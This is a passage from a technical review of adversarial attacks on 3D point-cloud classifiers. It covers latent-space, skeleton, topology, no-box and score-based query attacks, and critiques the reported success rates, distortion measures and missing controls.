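CFG's transfer rate, averaged over every pairing of PointNet, DGCNN and the two versions of PointNet++, was 53.1% at ε = 0.18, compared with 40.2% for PF-Attack. At ε = 0.45, the rates were 63.6% and 46.8%. CFG's advantage varied a lot between pairs. CFG clouds made on DGCNN fooled the single-radius PointNet++ 88.9% of the time, but those made on the several-radius version fooled DGCNN only 25.3% of the time. AdvPC reached 39.6% on that pair, or about 35.5% after removing DGCNN's ordinary errors.

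With DGCNN as the surrogate, CFG's lead over PF-Attack was smaller on real scans. In Pang and colleagues' supplementary results, the lead was 8.0–14.1 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 3.3–6.6 points on ScanObjectNN when the targets were PointNet and the two versions of PointNet++. This may be because a less specialised attack already fools the target on many of the noisy scans where CFG would succeed.

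Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025) combine feature attacks with momentum in *FAGA*. They found that single-step gradients overfit to the surrogate, so FAGA accumulates feature gradients over many steps. It also softens the labels used in the loss as the attack proceeds, to steer the attack towards flatter regions, where small differences between models should matter less. Gao and colleagues report that FAGA significantly outperforms earlier attacks. Testing it without momentum, at the same feature loss and measured distortion, would show how much momentum adds to a method like CFG.

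## Attacks through shape skeletons, latent spaces and generative models

Moving 1,024 points independently mostly produces clouds that don't look like any real object, and there is no particular reason to expect two networks trained on real objects to classify such clouds the same way. They are more likely to agree on a chair with thicker legs or a lower back, since both had to learn how chairs vary. Several attacks therefore change the shape as a whole, and that change determines how the points move.

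Most attacks of this kind use an autoencoder, as AdvPC does. But AdvPC uses it only to check the points it has moved, while these attacks change the latent code, typically a few hundred numbers, that the encoder passes to the decoder.

A decoder never reproduces a cloud exactly, which makes the results harder to interpret. The target model may misclassify a rebuilt cloud even when its latent code is unaltered, and such errors count as successes for the attack. A simple control is to pass clean clouds through the autoencoder and count the errors. The tests of MAT-Adv include this control, but the main results for CoSA, NoPain and a recent diffusion attack don't.

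### Editing a latent code

CoSA, by Tang and colleagues, treats each object as a mixture of typical members of its class. The attacker encodes the clean cloud P as a list of 384 numbers, z = Enc(P), and does the same for other objects of that class. K-means clustering then sorts the codes into five groups, and the group centres, called class prototypes, form the columns of a matrix D.

Next, the attacker finds a mixture of prototypes that comes close to z:

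$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \|z - D\alpha\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|\alpha\|_1$$

The second term favours mixtures that use few prototypes. The weights α* then stay fixed, and the attack changes the prototypes:

$$z' = (D + U\Gamma)\,\alpha^*$$

U holds three directions in the space of codes, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along each direction. For example, suppose a code has two numbers, the prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and both weights are 0.5. The unaltered mixture is (2, 1). If U holds only one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and Γ moves the first prototype by 1 and the second by −0.2, the mixture moves by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 along that direction, to (2.24, 1.32).

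The decoder turns z′ into a cloud. Over 2,000 steps, the attack adjusts U and Γ to make the surrogate misclassify that cloud, while penalising Chamfer and Hausdorff distance. It then clips the result to within ε of the original. Clipping requires pairing each decoded point with an original point, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how they paired them.

They also tested the attack without its two main parts. The table gives success rates in percent on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18.

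| Version of CoSA | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 92.7 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 23.6 |
| Low-rank change only | 96.1 | 32.2 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Prototypes only | 95.3 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Both | 97.7 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 |

Working in a latent space is not enough by itself to make an attack more successful. Without prototypes or the low-rank change, the attack fooled DGCNN 27.4% of the time, slightly less often than AOF, which has no autoencoder (29.4%). Nearly all of the improvement came from the prototypes. Adding the low-rank change to them raised the success rate by only about three percentage points on each target.

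The formula suggests why the low-rank change has so little effect. For a single cloud, α* is a fixed list of five numbers, so UΓα* is a single shift of the code. The attacker can choose U freely, so this shift can point anywhere in the 384-dimensional space, even if U has only one direction. The limit of three directions would matter if many objects had to share the same U, but the objective as printed fits U to one cloud at a time.

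The prototypes also restrict the attack less than one might expect, because nothing in the objective keeps U within the space they span. They do change the starting point from z to Dα*. Five prototypes can't capture everything in 384 numbers, so Dα* probably decodes to a more generic chair than the original, and some target models may misclassify it before the attack has changed anything. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to structure that all models associate with a class. They may be right, but a simple check would be to decode the unaltered Dα* and count the errors.

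The results don't depend much on which autoencoder is used. The standard version uses a modified Point-MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a cloud, and had an average transfer rate of 55.5%. With PointFlow, a generative model, in place of Point-MAE, the rate was 53.1%.

### Skeletons and cavities

MAT-Adv uses the medial axis transform, a representation whose numbers have an obvious meaning, unlike those in most latent codes. It describes an object's surface by the centres and radii of the largest spheres that fit inside the object. The centres form the medial axis, a kind of inner skeleton. For a round, straight chair leg, the axis is a line down the middle and every sphere has the radius of the leg. An attacker can thicken the leg by increasing the radii or bend it by moving the centres.

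In MAT-Adv, a network estimates 128 spheres from the point cloud, each with its own learned features. The decoder places eight points on every sphere, 1,024 in all, and uses the features to correct their positions. The attacker optimises changes to the spheres' centres, radii and features against a surrogate model. Each step leaves out the changes to a random half of the spheres, so the attack can't rely on only a few spheres. The idea comes from dropout, a common way to stop neural networks from overfitting.

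*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* tests dropout on ShapeNet Part, a dataset with 16 object categories. With PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18, dropout raised the attack's success rate on DGCNN from 25.2% to 29.0%. The largest gain was on PointConv at ε = 0.45, from 20.9% to 40.8%.

Rebuilding the clouds from their spheres explains little of this success. Four classifiers trained on the original clouds lost at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ones. The attack transferred well only when it changed the learned features as well as the spheres, so the skeleton alone doesn't explain the success.

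MAT-Adv beat the older attacks in most tests, but with DGCNN as the surrogate and ε = 0.45, it fooled Point Transformer 23.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for PF-Attack. According to the paper, the estimated skeleton can be less stable on shapes with thin parts or complex topology, which may weaken the attack.

Topo-ADV targets a shape's topological features, which are its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. It finds them with persistent homology, which tracks how features appear and disappear as the scale changes. For example, if 20 points are spaced evenly around a ring of radius 0.5 and a ball grows around each, neighbouring balls touch at a radius of about 0.08 and create a loop. The loop disappears at 0.5, when the balls fill the middle, so its lifetime is 0.42. A long lifetime usually indicates a real hole, while a short one may only reflect a gap between sampled points.

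Nampoothiry and colleagues made these lifetimes differentiable, so their attack can use gradients to move points in ways that change the lifetimes. It first shortens the 50 longest lifetimes of each kind of feature and later lengthens them. It also uses a classification loss, penalizes geometric distortion, and moves points only along the estimated surface.

The evidence that topology helps to fool the classifier is weak. With access to PointNet's gradients, the full attack fooled it 99.86% of the time, but the classification loss alone achieved 99.19%, and adding only the topology terms gave 99.09%. The full loss gives classification a weight of 10 and topology a weight of 0.001. One topology term is the squared difference between the clean and adversarial topological descriptions. As printed, the attack minimises this term, which would preserve the topology, so there is probably a sign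 error.

The attack changed the cavities considerably, as measured by how evenly lifetimes are spread across features, but hardly changed loops or separate pieces. However, any attack that moves many points may disturb small cavities between them, and Nampoothiry and colleagues didn't report the same measure for an attack without topology terms. They also didn't compare transfer with and without these terms, though transfer is where such changes would matter most. Topo-ADV's overall transfer rate doesn't show whether the terms help, since AdvPC transfers about as well without them.

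### Predicting vulnerable points from geometry

If different models depend on the same parts of a shape, an attacker may be able to find those parts without running a classifier on it. *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues, 2022) uses 14 geometric features to try to predict which points to delete.

They first needed examples of important points, which they took from known classifiers. Their saliency score measures how the loss L changes as a point moves towards the centre of the cloud, which approximates deleting it:

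$$s_i = -r_i^{1+\gamma}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre and γ is a setting. Naderi and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, then fitted a linear formula that predicts them from the features. Nine of the 14 features are:

- the distance between the point and the weighted average position of its neighbours, which is large at edges and corners
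- the three coordinates of that average position
- the three coordinates of the point's offset from its neighbours, weighted by how close they are
- the distance from the centre of the cloud
- the number of points within a radius of 0.1

Another feature is how far the point moves when a filter smooths the cloud. The last four describe how the edge measure and this distance vary among neighbouring points. The three offset coordinates had no significant effect for any of the three networks in the main analysis, but nearly all the other features did.

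The formula explained about 94% of the variation in the scores, according to the reported R², but the researchers fitted it only to the 50 to 200 highest-scoring points in each cloud. The figure therefore overstates how useful the formula is to an attacker, who has to pick those points out of all 1,024. When Naderi and colleagues tested the formula on this task, slightly more than half of the 200 predicted points were among the true top 200, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

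The Drop100 attack deletes the 100 points with the highest saliency scores. The table gives its success rates on ModelNet40, in percent. The first figure in each cell is for the source model's actual saliency scores, and the second is for scores from a formula fitted to them.

| Source of the scores | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 40.0 / 25.4 | 17.9 / 20.1 | 17.0 / 21.1 | 15.6 / 20.3 |
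| PointNet++ | 14.2 / 17.0 | 19.7 / 17.8 | 12.3 / 17.0 | 10.4 / 15.5 |
| DGCNN | 18.5 / 20.8 | 19.0 / 20.9 | 25.5 / 22.1 | 17.5 / 19.6 |
| PointConv | 11.9 / 16.3 | 12.9 / 16.7 | 15.3 / 17.7 | 22.0 / 21.6 |

The actual saliency scores worked better when the source and target were the same model, but the geometric formula worked better in all 12 pairs of different models. The formula probably smooths out quirks of the source model and keeps what the models have in common, such as their reliance on edges and extremities. The formula fitted to PointNet even did slightly better on PointNet++ than PointNet++'s own saliency scores (20.1% against 19.7%).

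These rates are low, however, and they include clouds that the model misclassifies even without an attack. In the cleanest test, the researchers averaged the formulas for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN and attacked PointConv, which was not used in the fitting. The attack had a success rate of 18.1%, but PointConv misclassifies 11.5% of clouds without any attack, so the deletions added only 6.6 percentage points. Deleting 100 random points gave 11.0%, no better than deleting none. Geometry does help identify which points matter, but deleting those points is a weak attack.

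### Making examples without a classifier

Earlier no-box attacks on images include one that uses an autoencoder and another that combines the coarse content of one image with the fine texture of a second. *NoPain* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to point clouds by blending the latent codes of two shapes.

To choose which shapes to blend, they use optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They encode every object in the dataset as $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and then find a map from random noise to these codes. A noise vector x goes to the code $y_k$ for which

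$$k = \arg\max_i\; \big(\langle y_i, x\rangle + h_i\big)$$

The offsets $h_i$ start at zero, and an optimiser adjusts them until each code receives an equal share of the noise. This divides the noise space into N cells, one per object. At the border between two cells, the output jumps from one code to the other. If the two codes are very different, Li and colleagues call the border a singular boundary. A mixture of the codes on either side should decode to a shape between the two objects, of a kind that is rare in classifiers' training data.

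As a one-dimensional example, suppose the only two codes are −1 and 3, and the noise follows a standard normal distribution. Each code should receive half the noise, so the border is at 0. A noise value of −0.01 goes to −1, while 0.01 goes to 3.

For a given object with code $y_i$, the attack picks a random x from its cell and looks for a neighbouring cell whose code is at a large enough angle to $y_i$. It then mixes the two codes:

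$$\hat{y} = \lambda_i y_i + \lambda_k y_k$$

The weights add up to 1, and the cell whose centre is closer to x gets the larger weight. In the example, the cell centres are at about −0.8 and 0.8. If x is 0.2, the distances are 1.0 and 0.6, so the weights are 0.375 and 0.625. The mixture is 1.5, well away from both original codes. The decoder turns this mixture into the adversarial cloud, with no further optimisation.

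The next table gives success rates in percent on ModelNet40. The first two attacks, AdvPC and the shape-invariant attack by Huang and colleagues, used PointNet++ as the surrogate.

| Attack | PointNet | PointConv | DGCNN | PCT | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 13.0 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Shape-invariant | 54.5 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 91.3 | 8.9 |
| NoPain with PointFlow | 97.7 | 72.2 | 88.6 | 81.7 | 0.028 |
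| NoPain with a diffusion autoencoder | 100 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 85.7 | 0.026 |

These rates are far higher than CoSA's, even though NoPain uses no surrogate. The 100% rate on PointNet should be treated with caution because PointNet was the hardest of four models for CoSA to fool. PointNet may also misclassify many clouds that the diffusion autoencoder rebuilds without blending, which could happen if the decoder slightly changes the scale or spacing of the points.

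Li and colleagues also chose the minimum angle and the number of neighbours by measuring success on PointNet, so the PointNet results aren't strictly no-box. The attack did well on the other three models with the same settings. It did worse on ShapeNet Part, where the version with the diffusion autoencoder succeeded 53.3–75.0% of the time.

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a second shape, but starts from the clean points. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an object by removing a little noise at each step, guided by the latent code of the object it should produce. The attack gives the model a clean cloud, such as a chair, and the latent code of an object from another class. Each step moves the chair towards the other object, while a distance penalty keeps it close to its original shape. A final penalty on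 squared movement reduces outliers.

It isn't clear what this attack needs from the target. The researchers say it uses no information from the attacked model, and their published objective contains only distances. But they also describe a query step that makes the added points more effective, without explaining what information this step gets from the target. The attack is no-box if it makes no queries; otherwise, the number of queries should appear beside its success rate.

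On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet++ and PointConv 86% of the time and CurveNet 87%. Another table in the paper gives 94.5% for PointConv, apparently under different settings. The rates in both tables include clouds that the models would misclassify even without the attack. On ShapeNet, the rates for individual classes ranged from 64% for chairs to 93% for benches, both on CurveNet.

### When the object itself changes

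The attacks differ in what they need and in what they do to the original object.

| Attack | Classifier used | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSA | Surrogate | Autoencoder, objects of the same class | The object, rebuilt from an altered code |
| MAT-Adv | Surrogate | Skeleton autoencoder | The object, rebuilt from altered spheres |
| Topo-ADV | Target, or a surrogate for transfer | None | The original points, moved |
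| Drop100 with predicted scores | Known classifiers, only to fit the formula | None | The original points, minus 100 |
| NoPain | None | Autoencoder trained on the dataset, codes of its objects | A blend of the object and another one |
| Diffusion attack | Probably none | Diffusion model, an object of another class | The object, pulled towards another class |

None of these attacks makes an object entirely from scratch. Even NoPain and the diffusion attack start from a particular object, keep its label, and count a success when the classifier gives a different one. This is reasonable for an attack that moves each point slightly, because a chair changed in this way is still a chair. It is less reasonable for an attack that blends objects. If NoPain mixes 60% of a chair's latent code with 40% of a stool's, "stool" may be the correct label for the result, but the attack would still count it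 as a PointNet error.

Success rates for blends therefore measure both how often the classifier makes a mistake and how often the object stops being a clear example of its class. Asking people to name the objects would separate the two. Wen and colleagues' survey of online participants shows that such tests are practical, although it didn't ask for names. Without such a test, NoPain's 88.7% on DGCNN and CoSA's 55.1% don't measure the same thing.

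No-box attacks also differ in how much the attacker needs to know. NoPain needs no classifier, but its autoencoder is trained on the same dataset as the target model. An attacker facing a company's private model may not have that data. Testing NoPain with an autoencoder trained on a different collection of shapes would be closer to that situation.

### How much distortion transfer costs

Attacks that transfer better usually distort the cloud more. The table combines Tang and colleagues' distortion measurements on PointNet with the transfer rates from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40 at ε = 0.18.

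| Attack | Chamfer (× 10⁻³) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | ℓ₂ movement (× 10⁻²) | Success on DGCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 0.041 | 0.609 | 0.272 | 1.4 |
| KNN | 0.461 | 2.132 | 1.420 | 6.0 |
| AdvPC | 0.889 | 0.710 | 2.381 | 22.4 |
| AOF | 1.661 | 1.251 | 4.215 | 29.4 |
| CoSA | 1.749 | 1.074 | 6.816 | 55.1 |
| PF-Attack | 2.529 | 2.004 | 6.972 | 24.8 |
| CFG | 3.561 | 2.611 | 9.307 | 39.3 |

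CoSA's Chamfer distance is about 43 times that of 3D-Adv, and CFG's is about 87 times. More distortion doesn't guarantee better transfer, since PF-Attack and CFG distort the cloud more than CoSA but transfer less well.

CoSA's advantage over AOF depends on how distortion is measured. CoSA has almost twice AOF's transfer success rate at nearly the same Chamfer distance, but it changes the cloud about 60% more by ℓ₂ movement. Its points probably slide along the surface, which barely changes the Chamfer distance. A person might not notice this sliding either, so Chamfer distance may be the fairer measure here.

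Tang and colleagues also varied the weight on CoSA's distortion penalty. As they raised it, success on the other models gradually fell, while success on PointNet, the surrogate, stayed about the same. So an attacker who only wants to fool the surrogate can keep the change small, and the extra distortion mainly improves transfer. Repeating this test for each attack would allow their transfer rates to be compared at the same distortion, which isn't possible from a table with one setting per attack.

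Part of CoSA's distortion comes from the decoder. Even with unaltered codes, the autoencoder produces a Chamfer distance of 0.00066, which is more than a third of CoSA's 0.00175 if the two measurements are comparable.

Chamfer distance is even harder to interpret when a decoder generates all the points anew. Replacing 1,024 random points on a sphere of radius 1 with another 1,024 random points on the same sphere leaves the shape unchanged, but the average squared distance from a new point to the nearest old one is about 4/1024, or 0.004. NoPain's Chamfer distances on ModelNet40 are 0.0022–0.0032. Objects with less surface area would give a lower figure, but much of NoPain's distance could still come from harmless resampling. Chamfer distance is therefore a poor measure here of how far the shape itself has moved towards another object.

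The diffusion attack's distortion is too large for this explanation. Zhao and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.017. Their formula squares the distances, so a typical point is about 0.13 from the nearest original point, or about an eighth of the width of the unit cube they scaled the objects to.

Topo-ADV's Chamfer distance is probably only a quarter lower than CFG's, and its reported ℓ₂ movement is more than twice as large. Nampoothiry and colleagues report Chamfer distances of 0.0024 for Topo-ADV and 0.32 for CFG, but the 0.32 probably lacks a factor of 10⁻² and should be 0.0032, because Tang and colleagues measured 0.0036 for CFG.

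## Gradient estimation and coordinate search from confidence scores

Most of the attacks described so far don't query the target until the adversarial cloud is finished. An attacker who can query the target and read its confidence in each class can instead measure how each change to the input affects those scores. Some score-based image attacks use these measurements to estimate the gradient and then follow it, as a white-box attack would. Others try a change and keep it only if it helps.

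*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient estimation and coordinate search as ways to lower the same quantity f, the model's confidence in its top class minus its confidence in the runner-up. The label changes when this gap closes.

### One coordinate at a time

The attack in *ZOO* (2017) measures the slope of the scores along each input number separately. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of image attacks, gives its formulas. If $f_0$ is the gap for the current input, and $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the gaps after raising or lowering the i-th number by a small constant h, then

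$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{f_+ - f_-}{2h}, \qquad \text{curvature} \approx \frac{f_+ + f_- - 2f_0}{h^2}$$

If raising a coordinate by 0.01 gives a gap of 0.497 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.503, the slope is −0.006/0.02 = −0.3, so the attacker should raise the coordinate. The second formula estimates how fast the slope changes, which helps the attacker choose the step size.

Estimating a full gradient with two queries per input value takes 6,144 queries for a cloud of 1,024 points and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance. At that price, one gradient would cost about $15 for the cloud and $720 for the image, and an attack needs many gradients.

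ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating a few randomly chosen pixel values as soon as it has estimated their slopes. It also searches a smaller version of the image first and samples the more important pixels more often. Sampling important points more often would work on a point cloud too, but enlarging a small pattern to fit the full input requires a grid, which a cloud lacks. The 30 sink points that Liu and colleagues used to deform shapes might be a substitute. They have only 90 coordinates, so estimating a gradient would take 180 queries.

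Max-pooling makes this kind of measurement wasteful. On average, 595 of PointNet's 1,024 points have no gradient, so if h is small enough, 3,570 of the 6,144 queries return exactly the same scores as the original cloud. With a larger h, some of these points would become the maximum for a feature and change the scores, but the slope estimates for the other points would be less accurate.

### Random directions

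Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for image attacks, change every number at once. The attacker draws n random directions $u_i$, each a list of Gaussian random numbers, and tests each one forwards and backwards:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

F is the confidence in the class the attacker wants, and σ sets the size of the test step. On ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 0.05, the attack made the model predict the chosen class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The coordinate-by-coordinate method needs far more queries than that for a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues report that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

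Random directions largely solve the problem of unchanged scores, because nearly every direction moves some critical points. But the attacker can't tell which points caused the change. Suppose only the first of three numbers affects the score, so the true gradient is (1, 0, 0), and the random direction is (0.5, −1, 2). The score changes at a rate of 0.5 along this direction, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5, −1, 2) = (0.25, −0.5, 1). The two numbers that don't affect the score get entries with larger absolute values than the one that does. These errors average out over many directions.

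How many directions this takes depends on the number of dimensions d. If the score is close to linear near the input, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

With 50 directions, or 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.13 for the cloud and 0.018 for the 224 × 224 image. Both estimates are poor, since a perfect one would have a cosine of 1, but the cosine for the cloud is seven times larger. Based on dimension alone, NES should suit point clouds well.

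The errors are easier to see on a point cloud, though, because faint noise that is hard to spot in a photograph makes a smooth surface look rough. Ilyas and colleagues change each input value by a fixed step, using only the sign of its estimated gradient, so even values with no real effect move by a full step. PointNet's non-critical points, which a white-box attack leaves in place, therefore drift at random. After 100 steps of 0.005 with independent errors, a coordinate would typically have drifted by 0.05 and a point by about 0.087, nearly the distance to its neighbour if 1,024 points are spread over a sphere of radius 1.

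### Keeping the changes that help

Random search skips the gradient. In Javeri and colleagues' notation, the attacker picks a direction $u_t$ and a step size μ, then computes

$$h_t = f(x_t+\mu u_t) - f(x_t)$$

If $h_t$ is negative, the gap has narrowed and the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another.

SimBA, an image attack from 2019, picks a random direction from a fixed orthogonal set, such as the individual pixels, and adds a step of size ε along it. If the model's confidence in the true class doesn't fall, SimBA tries subtracting the step instead. It never reuses a direction. SimBA keeps a helpful change as soon as a query finds it, whereas ZOO and NES use queries to estimate a gradient before each update.

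*Square Attack* (2019) changes a whole square of the image at a time. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, every candidate uses the full perturbation budget, and the attack stops at its first success.

Random search currently does better than gradient estimation on images. Javeri and colleagues compared several attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, allowing up to 1,000 queries per image and pixel changes of up to 0.05 of the brightness range. In the table, Bandit is a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. The query averages cover only successful attacks on undefended models.

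| Attack | Small images (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 98.0%, 186 queries | 87.1%, 252 queries |
| Square Attack | 99.4%, 112 queries | 99.5%, 134 queries |

A CIFAR-10 image has as many values as a cloud of 1,024 points. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many, so estimating its full gradient takes 49 times as many queries, yet Square Attack needs only about 20% more queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The number of queries needed for a full gradient is therefore a poor guide to how many a good attack needs.

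Square Attack is efficient because it changes square blocks of neighbouring pixels together, but a point cloud has no pixel grid. The closest equivalent would be to shift a patch of neighbouring points in the same direction, which would keep the surface smooth inside the patch but leave a step at its edge. If every coordinate also had to change by the full budget of 0.05, every point would move a distance of 0.087.

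### The few tests on point clouds

Nobody seems to have published a test of ZOO or Square Attack on point clouds, so the claim that they fail there is inferred from how point clouds differ from images. There is little research on score-based point-cloud attacks in general, and *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) mentions only "a few works" that attempt them.

Jiachen Sun and colleagues tested NES or close relatives of it in two papers, both times on defended models. In 2020, they attacked a PointNet trained on adversarial examples, using up to 2,000 queries per cloud and changing each coordinate by at most 0.05. The model classified 80.5% of clean clouds correctly. NES reduced its accuracy to 67.1%, and SPSA, which also tests random directions, reduced it to 69.2%. An iterative white-box attack reduced it to 24.3%.

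NES made the model misclassify about 17% of the point clouds it had classified correctly, while the white-box attack did so for 70%. Sun and colleagues take the weakness of the black-box attacks as a sign that the model is robust and isn't just masking its gradients. But 2,000 queries is less than a third of the number needed to estimate one gradient coordinate by coordinate, and more queries might have helped. Poor tuning may also have been a problem, since an attack that uses only the predicted label cut accuracy to 53.4% with the same number of queries.

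The second test gave a very different result for networks with neighbour links. In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) attacked three adversarially trained models, again with a limit of 0.05. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent. PGD is an iterative gradient attack, and APGD is a version that adjusts its own step size. Nattack builds on NES. As *AdvFlow* (2020) explains, it looks for a distribution of adversarial inputs within the budget instead of a single one.

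| Attack | What the attacker uses | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| PGD | Gradients | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| APGD | Gradients | 40.5 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| SPSA | Scores | 56.7 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Nattack | Scores | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

(The paper labels the APGD row "AutoAttack". The standard AutoAttack suite includes Square Attack, but Sun, Nie and colleagues used only APGD.)

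On DGCNN and PCT, the score-based attacks did far better than white-box PGD, despite having less access to the model. Sun, Nie and colleagues attribute this to the layers that look up each point's nearest neighbours. A white-box gradient misses the jumps in output that occur when neighbours swap. A score-based attack compares real outputs, which include those jumps, and averaging over many random directions smooths them out. PointNet has no such layers, and the score-based attacks did slightly worse than PGD on it, which is consistent with this explanation.

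The roughness that random directions cause could also explain the result. Moving every point by up to 0.05 per coordinate rearranges many neighbour links whether or not the directions are well chosen. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, because if it fooled DGCNN nearly as often, the gradient estimates contributed little. Sun, Nie and colleagues also give no query counts, so the attacks may have needed too many queries to be practical for a real attacker. Still, gradient estimation from scores left DGCNN with 5.4% accuracy, so it is hard to argue that the method simply fails in 3D.

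### SI-Adv: sliding sensitive points along the surface

The best-known score-based attack designed for point clouds is SI-Adv, the shape-invariant attack by Huang and colleagues. They call it the first query-based attack on point cloud recognition, which overlooks the 2020 tests of NES and SPSA. It is a version of SimBA that uses a surrogate to decide which points to try first and in which direction to move them. For each cloud, it works as follows:

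1. Estimate the normal $n_i$ at each point $p_i$. The attacker takes the point's nearest neighbours q and forms the matrix $C_i = \sum_q (q-p_i)(q-p_i)^T$. Neighbours on a smooth surface spread out sideways and hardly at all along the normal, so the normal is the eigenvector of $C_i$ with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the surrogate's loss at each point, and remove the part that points off the surface: $t_i = g_i - (g_i\cdot n_i)\,n_i$.
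3. Rank the points by the length of $t_i$. This is the sensitivity map.
4. Move the top-ranked point by ε along $t_i$ and query the target. If its confidence in the true class falls, keep the move. If not, try the opposite direction, and if that fails too, put the point back.
5. Go on to the next point until the label changes or the points run out.

For example, suppose a point's normal is (0, 0, 1) and the surrogate's gradient there is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). Removing the component along the normal leaves (0.3, 0.4, 0), so the sensitivity is 0.5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). With ε = 0.32, the attacker tries shifting the point by (0.192, 0.256, 0) and then, if necessary, by (−0.192, −0.256, 0).

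Testing both directions matters because the sensitive points are much more consistent across models than the directions in which to push them. It also limits the attack to at most 2,048 queries after the first one for a cloud of 1,024 points, compared with 6,144 for SimBA, which has to consider three coordinates per point.

The attack comes with a bound on total movement. After T steps,

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$$

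Each step moves a different point, so the squared lengths of the moves add up. After T moves of length ε, their sum is $T\varepsilon^2$, and the total perturbation has length $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.32 and 25 moved points, this is 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. Plain SimBA has the same bound because its directions are also orthogonal.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the shape looks the same. A point that slides 0.32 along a tangent plane from a sphere of radius 1 ends up 0.05 above the surface. At the edge of a tabletop, the same slide can leave it 0.32 away from the surface. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well on strongly curved surfaces, where the estimated normals are also less accurate, and suggest smaller steps and more iterations there. This may be a common problem, because classifiers often depend most on corners and extremities.

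### What the sensitivity map saves

Huang and colleagues compared SI-Adv with SimBA and with SimBA+, which uses the surrogate's raw gradient to narrow the search. DGCNN was the surrogate, and every attack used ε = 0.32. The targets include PAConv, which adapts its convolutions to the positions of the points, and SimpleView, which classifies depth images made from the cloud. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries on ModelNet40.

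| Target | SimBA | SimBA+ | SI-Adv | Queries saved by SI-Adv over SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 94.9%, 683.8 | 95.5%, 603.4 | 95.8%, 417.0 | 39% |
| CurveNet | 100%, 114.5 | 100%, 98.9 | 99.9%, 81.5 | 29% |
| PAConv | 100%, 73.2 | 100%, 67.4 | 100%, 53.9 | 26% |
| SimpleView | 100%, 119.5 | 100%, 115.8 | 100%, 101.6 | 15% |

SimBA, changed only to move coordinates instead of pixels, succeeded on 94.9% to 100% of the clouds. On three of the four networks it needed 73 to 120 queries, about as many as Square Attack needs on images, though the limits on distortion aren't comparable. These results are clear evidence against the claim that 2D methods fail in 3D. SI-Adv needs fewer queries than SimBA and its changes are somewhat less visible, but its success rate is hardly higher.

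The large step probably explains why points with zero gradient don't stop SimBA. A shift of 0.32 is about three times the spacing between points on a sphere of radius 1, so a point that contributed nothing can often move far enough to set a new maximum. PointNet, which has the most extreme pooling, was the easiest target for SI-Adv, with 99.9% success after an average of 29.9 queries. NES had to stay within 0.05 per coordinate and attack a hardened model, so its poor result on PointNet doesn't show that gradient estimation is worse than coordinate search.

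Huang and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.08 to 0.32. Larger steps needed far fewer queries but distorted the clouds more. The table uses the largest step, so it shows the attacks with the fewest queries and the most visible distortion.

The 39% saving on PointNet++ may come mostly from failed attacks. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their averages include failures, but their results on defended models suggest they do, because the average rises as the success rate falls. If each failed attack used up all its directions, it took 6,145 queries with SimBA and 2,049 with SI-Adv. SimBA failed on 5.1% of the clouds and SI-Adv on 4.2%, so failures would account for 313 of SimBA's average of 683.8 queries and 86 of SI-Adv's 417.0. Successful attacks would then average about 390 queries with SimBA and 345 with SI-Adv, a saving of only 11%. The other three rows avoid this problem because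 almost every attack succeeded.

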